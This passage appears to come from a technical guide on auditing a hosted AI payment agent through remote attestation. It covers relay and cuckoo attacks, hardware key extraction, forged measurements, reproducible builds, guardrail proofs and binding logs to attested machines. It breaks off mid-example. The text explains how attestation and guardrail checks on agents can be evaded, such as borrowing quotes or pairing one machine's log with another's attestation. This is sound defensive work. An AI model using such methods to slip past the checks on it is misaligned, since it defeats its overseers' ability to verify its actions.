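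Two valid reports, one from each component, may still come from different machines. According to a press article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can use a genuine one from another GPU. RFC 9334 describes a pattern for devices with several components, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the others and sends it on. *Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, 2026) proposes that the lead attester sign a hash of each component's evidence, so that replacing a report later would break the signature. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) defines a joint result for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, with the stated aim of preventing substitution.

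The signed hash shows which GPU report the lead attester collected, but it doesn't by itself show that this GPU ran the model. For that, the measured software has to confirm that the GPU that produced the report is at the other end of its encrypted connection. The auditor may also have to consider two verifiers, since Intel's attestation service checks the processor's quote itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with its own reference values.

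### Which machine signed the quote

An operator can also borrow a quote from another machine. Suppose the operator runs an altered agent on machine A and leaves machine B untouched. When the verifier sends A a nonce, A forwards it to B and returns the valid quote that B signs. The signature, certificates, firmware, nonce and measurements all pass the verifier's checks, but the quote describes B rather than A.

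*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) named the cuckoo attack after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In Parno's example, Alice is using a computer infected with malware. The malware sends her challenge to a TPM that the attacker owns, which has a genuine endorsement certificate. The certificate shows that the endorsement key belongs to a real TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

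Parno put the situation into formal logic and derived a contradiction. Alice's computer is physically secure, and it reports that the attacker's TPM is inside it. If Alice believes the report, she concludes that the TPM is also physically secure and that she can trust both it and the computer. But the attacker actually has the TPM and can attack its hardware, so she can trust neither. The faulty premise is that Alice can rely on a computer's own report of which TPM it contains.

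Timing the reply to detect a distant TPM doesn't work, because a TPM of that period took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth several times. Cutting the network connection doesn't work either, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malware in advance.

Alice needs either a direct hardware connection to the TPM or a trustworthy statement of which key belongs to which computer. Of the readily deployable options, Parno preferred having the manufacturer supply a short hash of the TPM's key that the user could type into a checking device. The auditor of a hosted agent may never see the machine, so a third party would have to certify which key belongs to it. Parno notes that this only shifts the problem to the third party, which must then find out which TPM is where.

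Later designs look for technical ties between the TEE and the TPM. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers an attacker who starts a protected virtual machine locally but forwards its TPM requests to an honest cloud host. If the verifier only compares the nonces and measurements in the two sets of evidence, the attacker can pass the check by making them match across both machines. The evidence therefore also has to show that the TEE and the TPM are in the same chassis.

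*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses keys that depend on the hardware. One protected program receives the verifier's nonce and encrypts it, and a second, which serves the application, must decrypt it. The two programs derive the same key if they run on the same machine under the same conditions. If someone relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

A customer about to send data needs to know which machine will receive it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) requires that the environment the client approves is also the one that receives its data, and notes that stolen reusable credentials have defeated some earlier designs. One way to link the connection to the approved environment is to put a public key into the quote. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the hardware signs the measurement together with data chosen by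 the virtual machine, which can be the hash of a key generated inside it. A machine that later proves it holds the matching private key is the attested one, unless the key has leaked.

In the disputed payment, the auditor can begin with the contract. If it lists the keys of the operator's machines, the auditor can check whether all three quotes came from listed machines and whether the same machine produced each one. This would rule out the use of someone else's TPM, but an operator with two listed machines could still use one to answer the verifier at 00:00, 12:00 and 24:00 and the other to make payments.

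## Finding out what the measurement covers

A matching measurement shows only that the measured parts of a system are the expected ones, and an agent has many parts from several suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes five parties: the cloud company that runs the machines, the model's supplier, the agent's developer, the companies that offer tools, and the user who provides the input. Each can change what the agent does, sometimes without changing the measurement.

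### The parts of an agent

Firmware and the operating system are the easiest parts to cover, because measurement starts with them. For a protected virtual machine, the launch measurement normally covers the machine's own firmware and may also cover the kernel. The quote gives version numbers for the physical processor's firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that these include a minimum version below which the platform cannot roll back its firmware.

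Linux can also measure files that it opens after startup. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files according to a policy and adds each hash to a register that software cannot roll back. IMA does not hash files that the policy leaves out, so the auditor needs to see the policy as well as the list of hashes.

The agent program may be part of the starting image, or a file that IMA hashes, or a container, which packages a program with most of its libraries. For a container in a protected virtual machine, the auditor has to check the launch measurement, the hash of the policy that sets which containers may run, and the container's hash inside that policy. A match on the launch measurement alone shows only that the machine was ready to run some container. Imamura also warns that a library installed outside the program can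 change while the program's hash stays the same.

Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are often not measured because operators load these very large files after startup. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes attestation of a whole virtual machine, including the weights, but this has to be set up deliberately, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do so. In Imamura's arrangement, an open-source server hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash into the attestation evidence. The auditor can rely on that hash because the server is also measured and its code is public. Adapters, small files of extra weights that customize a model, need to be hashed too, because an adapter can change the agent's behavior without changing the main file.

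The system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, is short and easy to hash, but many developers keep it secret. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt against approved values before each run. So far this exists only as a simulation, which doesn't sign its checks or measure the program files or the host. Someone who controlled a real host could presumably alter the checks.

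A safety filter can be measured like any other program if the measurement includes its settings and any model it uses. A tool list can also be measured if the developer fixes it at startup, but not if the agent discovers new tools as it works. The check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* identifies a tool by its module and function name, so an edited tool that kept both names might pass. Even a complete tool list does not cover the software that the tools connect to, such as the bank's payment service, which runs on the bank's computers.

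An agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next, has no reference value because its contents keep changing. Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, encrypts each note and attaches a counter, so whoever runs the storage cannot edit a note or restore an old copy undetected. But if a fraudster tricks the agent into recording a false account number, Omega will protect that note too.

The quote does not cover a model that another company runs and the agent calls over the internet. The measured program can fix which address it contacts and which certificate it accepts, so the auditor can learn where the prompt went. But the auditor has to rely on the other company to know which model answered, unless that company offers its own attestation or some proof of what its service returned.

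Developers can design a measurement to cover much more. Omega's report covers the agent's code, model, adapters, policy, input and result, and Omega reuses earlier measurements of the platform to save time. However, Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check, and they do not try to defend against later compromise.

### Giving a hash some meaning

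Even for a measured part, an auditor can learn very little from the hash alone. Imamura points out that if the software is secret, a match shows only that something with this hash is running. The auditor then depends entirely on whoever supplied the reference value. If the payment agent's developer had programmed it to secretly skim a little from each transfer, the hash would still match.

Published source code lets the auditor look for such a routine, but the running program may not have come from that source. The auditor can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, libraries, compiler and instructions produce bit-for-bit identical output on any machine. The auditor can then build the program, compute its expected measurement and compare that with the quote, without trusting the developer's build machine.

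Many programs fail this test for mundane reasons. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) mentions compilers that insert the current time, parallel builds that write their output in varying order, and linkers that record full file paths. One dependency built in any of these ways is enough to change the program's final hash. Nix, a build system that fixes the inputs and the environment, helps a good deal but cannot guarantee identical output if the compiler behaves differently from run to run.

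An attested build avoids the need for a second build. The developer compiles the program inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a hash of a document listing the source version, dependencies, compiler and output. The auditor then has to know that the build environment was sound, which is the original problem with a different program. Arko and Asad, whose company develops the Kettle build tool, handle this by making Kettle itself reproducible. They also say that an attested build does not show that the source code is safe.

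A public log of software releases can also help prevent an operator from secretly running a special version for one customer. If the auditor accepts only measurements that appear in the log, a malicious build has to leave a public record. But the Trusted Computing Group, which develops the TPM standard, cautions in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that software can appear in the log without anyone having inspected it. The group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it leads to something like an audit. Since nobody can audit everything, it suggests having all of a vendor's customers rely on one good audit.

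Imamura extends this to secret source code by running the audit inside a TEE. One certificate links the hash of the source to the program's measurement, and another links the same source hash to the audit's findings. If the hashes match and the program's measurement matches the running machine's, the auditor knows, without seeing the code, that the running program came from source code with those findings. A developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the audits they require. The prototype scanned a Python script with a security checker and produced the audit certificate, but did not test the whole chain.

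### A public wrapper around a private agent

Some developers will publish their safety filter but not their agent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a public program wrapped around a private agent. The wrapper contains a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. The wrapper starts first, inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. It then loads the agent, which is not measured, and passes all exchanges between the agent and its language model through the guardrail.

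The wrapper obtains a signed attestation that contains its own measurement and $\text{Hash}(x, r)$, where $x$ is the user's message and $r$ is the agent's answer. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes the hash, and checks the signature. If everything matches, the published guardrail ran when the agent produced that answer.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to people on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments, and simulated three kinds of tampering. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement did not match in 10 of 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the attestation, the signature check failed in 100 of 100. When they changed the answer shown to the user, the hash did not match in 100 of 100. These results suggest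 the implementation is sound, but any working system of hashes and signatures should produce them. None of the three tests covered whether a harmful answer could get past an intact guardrail.

The agent and its guardrails took 25% to 38% longer to run in the TEE. The largest percentage increase was in generating an answer, which took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and the user's check added about 5. The TEE machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw.

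The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger limitation. On a set of real user conversations, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its alarms were correct. A valid proof can therefore accompany an answer that the filter should have blocked. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

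A private agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also interfere with the wrapper and bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text that cannot execute, such as prompts. In the version they built for OpenClaw, the hash leaves out the user's message, so an auditor could confirm the answer but not which question it answered. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the Llama Guard model both ran on outside services, so the measurement covered the code that called them but not the models themselves.

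### Certifying a test result

A customer may care less about a model's hash than about the model's test score. Property attestation ties the score to the hash of the tested model, but it doesn't show whether a good score predicts good behavior.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for a model owner and an auditor who do not trust each other. The owner sends encrypted weights into a TEE, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and its questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The signed statement goes into a public log. When a user wants to use the model, a TEE loads it, compares its hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the response, the model and the test result.

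Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. To save memory, they compressed each weight to 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared its results with those of an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
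| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of a processor without an enclave. The design also lets an owner test a compressed model, certify that it came from the full model, and then deploy the full one. An auditor should be wary, because the two models may score differently. The 7.5-point gap on MMLU gives some idea of the difference, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

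*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the protected system to GPUs, using Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100. For a test of a model, the quote covers the hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation.

Large datasets create a difficulty because they stay on a disk that the operator controls, and programs often read the records in random order. If the system hashed the dataset once at the start, the operator could swap records afterwards. If it kept an ordinary running hash of the records as it read them, each order would give a different value. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ at the moment of reading, and multiply the results in a finite field:

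$$\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but replacing a record or moving it to another position changes the product. The method works only for tasks that read every record exactly once.

For the MMLU test, this protection accounted for 0.9% to 2.5% of the running time when the data fitted in protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when it stayed on disk. The relative slowdown was much larger for certifying a single answer, which took 43 seconds instead of 15 with Llama-3.1-8B, mostly because the system had to hash the whole model. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, so a payment agent would do better to certify a whole session than each payment separately.

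Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated prover, assuming the hardware is sound. An operator could still repeat a query until they got a convenient answer and certify only that one. To limit this, the researchers suggest that verifiers issue expiring nonces and ask for proof of the whole session, including the earlier prompts and answers.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights and the prompt behind entry 731 could run the model again to see whether it orders the same transfer. A different result would prove little, because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same weights and prompt can produce different outputs. Sokolov notes that an auditor would need the sampling settings and the starting state of the random number generator to repeat a run, and that the attestation would have to cover both.

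Removing the random choice of tokens does not guarantee that a model will produce the same output each time. Computers round the results of additions, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the texts then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model always took its top-ranked token and still produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU matched the first run token for token.

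Some software for running models now has modes intended to remove this variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode gave identical results in every comparison, but with Gemma-3-4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every type of test. The researchers' own engine gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved formally that it should. But their guarantee applies to a fixed model and configuration, so the operator would need to have used such an engine on the day of the payment, and the auditor would need the same set-up.

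Karvonen and colleagues take another approach, which is to tolerate small differences and measure them. The operator and the checker share a random seed, which fixes a noise value $g_i$ for each possible token $i$. If the model gives that token the score $\ell_i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, both parties should choose the token with the highest value of

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

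The checker feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it subtracts the $z$ of the recorded token from the $z$ of the token it would have chosen. The difference is zero when the two tokens are the same, small when rounding has changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and large when the model was very unlikely to choose the recorded token. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

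A single payment instruction may contain only a few dozen tokens, so the auditor would get a firmer result from checking many of the day's 1,000 entries together. Still, a large difference in the middle of entry 731's account number would be suspicious by itself, because rounding alone seldom causes one. A good match would show that the approved model plausibly produced the recorded text from the recorded prompt, but not that it did so at 17:40. The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the full prompt to run the check, so it is impossible if the log holds only hashes and nobody kept the originals.

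With a cryptographic proof of the computation, the auditor would not have to run the model, but producing the proof is still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours for one inference with a large model, and its proof covered a sample of five of the computation's 163 chunks.

### What the disputed payment's measurement covers

Suppose the payment agent runs in a protected virtual machine. Its starting image contains the operating system, the agent program, a filter that blocks payments above a limit, and a fixed tool list. The developer publishes the source and the build is reproducible, so the auditor can compute the reference value independently. The operator loads the system prompt after startup, keeps the agent's memory in a database, and uses a model that another company runs.

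| Part | Covered by the measurement? | What the auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Yes | Whether anyone altered them in memory after startup |
| Agent program, payment filter and tool list | Yes | Whether they handle a misleading invoice well |
| System prompt | No | What instructions the agent had at 17:40 |
| Memory | No | Whether a false note supplied the account number |
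| Model | No | Which model answered, and whether it had changed since the morning |
| Invoices and the bank's service | No | Whether the invoice was genuine and what the bank did |

An employee could have changed the system prompt at 17:30 to give a supplier a new account number without changing any of the three attestation results. The payment filter would not have stopped the transfer if the amount was below the limit. The auditor should therefore ask the operator for the prompt that was in use at 17:40. If the measured program recorded a hash of each prompt when loading it, the auditor can check that the operator has produced the right prompt.

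## When the hardware or the cryptography fails

A quote is good evidence only if the operator cannot extract the signing key from the hardware and nobody can forge a signature without that key. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys or gotten genuine hardware to sign false measurements. In December 2026, two AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

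### Attacks on the hardware

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Server processors encrypt protected memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the memory through the interposer can therefore recognize repeated values and sometimes work out secrets from them.

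WireTap used this weakness against SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the researchers had a signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged with the key.

In Battering RAM, the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, says the device costs less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can expose SGX attestation keys.

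In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to current servers, which use DDR5 memory. They built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. From an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date attestation status, they extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. On AMD's processors they didn't extract the attestation key, but they did extract signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker could extract an agent's log-signing key in the same way.

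An attacker may not need a key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build an interposer that discards selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as current because the encryption does not check that data is the latest version. On Intel's TDX, the researchers replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger, optional mode for protecting memory.

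Mior, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, requires control of the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, and of the BIOS, the server's startup firmware, but it does not require an interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which a malicious virtual machine obtained signed reports that described a harmless one. In another test, the researchers could read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They ran Mior on only one processor model, though they think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

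BadFuse, the attack Shen and Qin (2026) describe in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also uses only software. It extracts the secret that AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors use to derive their attestation keys.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | Attestation key obtained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access | Possible on SGX, according to Intel |
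| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's software | Yes on Intel, but other keys on AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | Yes, through the root secret |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, then control of the host's software | No, but TDX signed a false measurement |
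| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | No, but the processor signed a false measurement |

### What the makers promise

AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and kept it for the newer TEE.fail attack (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025).

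Under the threat model in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a customer trusts the company that hosts the machine to look after the hardware but not to control the software.

This division makes some sense for a large cloud provider. An engineer who can log in to a server may never enter the building that houses it, and the provider has little to gain from falsifying one customer's payment. The division makes much less sense for an operator that runs its own server and has a disputed transfer to explain. That operator can open the machine at any time, and the equipment may cost less than the transfer was worth. An auditor who uses a quote as evidence against such an operator is relying on a protection the maker never offered.

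Imamura argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine, even if the threat model formally covers that case, and recommends a neutral host. If the operator in the disputed payment rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider, the operator controls neither the hardware nor the hypervisor. To carry out any of the attacks in the table, the operator would need help from someone at the provider or another flaw.

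The makers cannot dismiss Mior or BadFuse on the same grounds, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host. Mior points out that AMD's threat model explicitly treats the startup firmware modified in the attack as untrusted.

### Patches

A patch for a software flaw helps an auditor only if the quote shows that the machine had installed it. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how Intel issues updated components and how relying parties can use attestation to check for them. AMD's fix for Mior is arriving in stages. The security processor's firmware is dated August 12, 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. A quote from October might therefore come from a machine that was still vulnerable, even if its operator installed updates promptly.

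The interposer attacks are harder to fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a processor could recover from a flaw in its firmware. In simplified form, the processor starts from a root secret $s_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

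$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives a key derived from a secret, $s_v$. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can hash its secret to compute those for versions 9 and 8, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the secret for version 11. After an update to version 11, the verifier can therefore distinguish the patched firmware from an older version falsely reported as version 11.

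BadFuse defeats this design by obtaining the root secret, $s_{255}$. The attacker installs outdated firmware with a known flaw, extracts the secret, and can then compute the key for every version, including versions AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin reported this to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. The earlier flaw still matters to an auditor because it is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, so an operator who owns one of these processors can still reinstall the old firmware.

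### Revocation

The maker can revoke a leaked key's certificate only after somebody discovers the leak. The machines in the WireTap and TEE.fail experiments had fully trusted status when the researchers took their keys.

Each SGX machine has its own key, so a leak exposes only one machine's identity. Keysight (2025) still describes the effect as "Break Once, Run Everywhere", because a verifier cannot tell from a quote whether the key that signed it has leaked. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can use one stolen key to impersonate any number of machines. A verifier that accepts only listed machines is vulnerable only if the leaked key belongs to one of them.

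A quote signed between the theft and the revocation may be genuine or forged, and its signature looks the same either way.

### Proof of where a machine stands

Since the interposer attacks require physical access, a verifier can ask for evidence that a machine belongs to an organization with a secure data center. In Sakurai's design, the organization signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the identifier in the quote or in the maker's certificates with the one in the organization's certificate. If an attacker signs a quote with a key stolen from a processor at home, the identifiers don't match, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on rented cloud machines.

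The organization can also revoke its own certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the maker.

Other designs provide similar evidence. AMD can issue a special attestation key to a registered cloud provider, while Intel lets a machine's owner sign an endorsement of the machine. The design in *Proof of Cloud* combines the TEE with a TPM that the infrastructure's owner vouches for. Sakurai objects that a TPM has its own vulnerabilities and adds several hundred milliseconds to each check.

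These certificates show which organization is responsible for a machine, and they are only as trustworthy as that organization's honesty and physical security. Sakurai's threat model excludes an attacker who can reach the organization's own machines. In the disputed payment, a certificate from an independent cloud provider would make an interposer attack by the operator much less likely. A certificate signed by the operator wouldn't help rule out that attack, because the auditor's concern is that the operator is dishonest.

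### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Even perfect protection of a key is of little use if someone can forge its signatures. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic algorithms that internet security relies on. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, they date from the design of the algorithms.

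The companies say the findings do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say these algorithms rest on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days earlier with seven other companies, backs the US government's call for everyone to move as soon as possible.

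The December 5 statement does not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing an attack would take, or whether anyone could use one to forge a signature. The companies are withholding their methods. The weaknesses probably concern key exchange, signatures, or both, because the proposed remedy is NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace methods for those uses but not ordinary hash functions.

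SEV-SNP signs its quotes with the signature scheme ECDSA P-384 and measures software with the hash function SHA-384. Nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can say whether they affect ECDSA. The statement gives an auditor no basis for rejecting this month's quotes, but it does give good reason to preserve them in a form that could still be trusted if the signature scheme were broken.

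### Old logs and broken signatures

A signature does not show when it was made. Suppose that in 2030 someone finds a practical way to compute private keys from public ones in the scheme that protects the agent's log. Anyone with that method could then write a new version of entry 731, date it 2026 and give it a valid signature. The operator could also disown the genuine entry by blaming a forger. Quotes and certificates have the same problem, since someone who could forge the processor maker's signature could produce them for a processor that does not exist.

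The auditor can still rely on an old signature if other evidence shows that it existed before forgery became possible. A timestamping service can provide that evidence by signing a hash of the file together with the date. Because the service's signature may eventually weaken too, whoever keeps the log has to obtain a new timestamp under a stronger scheme while the old one is still sound. The new timestamp should cover the log, its signatures and the previous timestamp. It should also cover the quotes, certificates and revocation lists of the time, because the auditor will need them to check the old signatures.

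A hash can also show a log's age without a signature, if many independent parties have kept copies of the hash from the start. A forger would have to find a different log with the same hash, which is much harder than finding a collision (any two files with the same hash). Collisions are still dangerous if the operator writes the log, because the operator could prepare two versions with the same hash, publish that hash, and choose between the versions later.

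Post-quantum signatures protect records made after the operator starts using them. Re-signing an old log shows only that it existed in that form at the time of re-signing. Post-quantum schemes can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Signing each record under two unrelated schemes is a sensible precaution, because a forger then has to break both.

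An operator can change how its software signs the log, but not how the processor signs quotes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel's plans for confidential computing include post-quantum cryptography. Servers already in use may keep using older signatures for years, so their quotes need timestamps even if the log has a post-quantum signature.

### If the platform's key had leaked a week earlier

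If somebody had extracted the attestation key of the payment agent's server seven days before the disputed transfer, the three attestation results could look the same as they do now. Whoever holds the key can sign a quote containing the approved measurements and the verifier's fresh nonce, so neither the matching measurements nor the nonce would show what was running on the day of the transfer.

The auditor can still show that nobody changed the log after an outside commitment, and that a particular key signed it. But the results no longer show that only approved software held that key, or that the software was intact at 17:40. One of the operator's employees could have replaced the agent and written entry 731 by hand.

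The leaked key is more useful to the operator than to a stranger. Either could forge quotes with it, but a stranger would also need a way into the operator's log and a way to answer the verifier in the server's place, both of which the operator already has.

A quote from ten days before the payment remains useful evidence if a timestamp proves its age. If the quote included a hash of the log's public key, it could show that approved software held the matching private key at that time. But someone with enough access to steal the platform's key may also have been able to copy the log's private key from memory.

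The maker's revocation list might show that the server's certificate was revoked three weeks after the payment. The auditor would then have to look for the earliest date the theft could have happened, for instance in the data center's visitor records, and set aside any quote signed after that date. If nobody has noticed the theft, the list won't show it. The theft would not affect the bank's record of the transfer.

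## Tying log entries to the attested system

Even if the three quotes in the disputed payment are genuine and fresh and match the reference values, they describe only a machine, and nothing so far shows that this machine wrote the log.

An operator with two machines could exploit that without breaking any cryptography. One machine would make the payments with an edited agent while the other, running the approved agent, answered the verifier. The operator would then give the auditor the first machine's log and the second machine's attestation results. Every signature would verify, even though the log and the attestation results describe different systems. Including the attested machine's measurement in the log would not help, because anybody can copy a hash into a file.

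Kamimura describes two variations. In a replay, the operator pairs a valid attestation from one context with a log from another, such as an earlier month's attestation with this month's log. In a diversion, the operator shows the log of a properly attested machine although a different machine did the work. A diversion is harder to catch because the log and the attestation belong together. The auditor would have to connect the attested machine to the payment, for example by finding that the bank received an instruction signed with a key that the quote also covers.

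### Three ways to bind an entry

Software that requests a quote can include a small amount of data of its choice (64 bytes on AMD's SEV-SNP), which the hardware signs but does not interpret. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a report proves that the software in the virtual machine supplied these bytes, so their meaning depends on the measured code that chose them.

The binding with the least overhead uses this field once, at startup. The measured software generates a key pair inside the TEE, hashes the public key and requests a quote with that hash in the data field. From then on, the recorder signs every log entry with the private key. The auditor checks the quote, confirms that the public key hashes to the value in it, and uses the key to verify the signature on entry 731. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a design for confidential safety audits of AI models, uses a key created at startup in this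 way to protect a user's connection. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's log, whose first record is an attestation tied to the signing key and the current boot.

This works only while the key stays under the attested software's control. The auditor has to check in the source code that the program generates the key itself and has no way to export it. If the program saves the key to disk so that it survives a restart, the auditor also needs to know which programs can decrypt the saved copy.

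Another method is to request a new quote for each action. The recorder puts the entry's hash and a fresh nonce into the quote's data field, and a later change to either one makes the check fail. Jin and colleagues attest each answer in a similar way, though without a nonce in the hash. The nonce helps show when the hardware signed the quote only if it came from someone other than the operator. An auditor who arrives weeks later can't have sent a nonce at 17:40, so another party, such as the bank, must have sent it and kept a record.

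Who can request a quote also matters. In a TEE, only software inside the isolated area can do so. On a server with an ordinary TPM, an administrator may be able to request a quote over a forged entry, which the TPM will sign along with the approved startup measurements.

The remaining method adds each entry's hash to a TPM register:

$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{entry})$$

As with startup measurements, the register's final value reflects every entry in order, so a single quote can cover a whole day's log. Intel's TDX and Arm's equivalent have such registers for measurements taken after launch, but SEV-SNP doesn't, so a virtual machine on it needs a virtual TPM. In *PS-UIE* (2026), a monitor in the most privileged layer of such a machine logs security events, including which programs ran. The monitor adds each record's hash to a virtual TPM's register, and Linux only passes the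 log on.

The auditor should ask which register the recorder used. On ordinary PCs, software can reset register 16 without a restart, because the TPM standard sets it aside for debugging. *PS-UIE* uses register 16 in its virtual TPM, so its protection depends on Linux being unable to reset that register.

### A worked example

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit values and a toy rule. The rule multiplies the register's old value by 37, adds the new entry's hash, and keeps the last three digits. The register holds 250 before the agent logs an entry whose hash is 730.

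| Entry | Entry's hash | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
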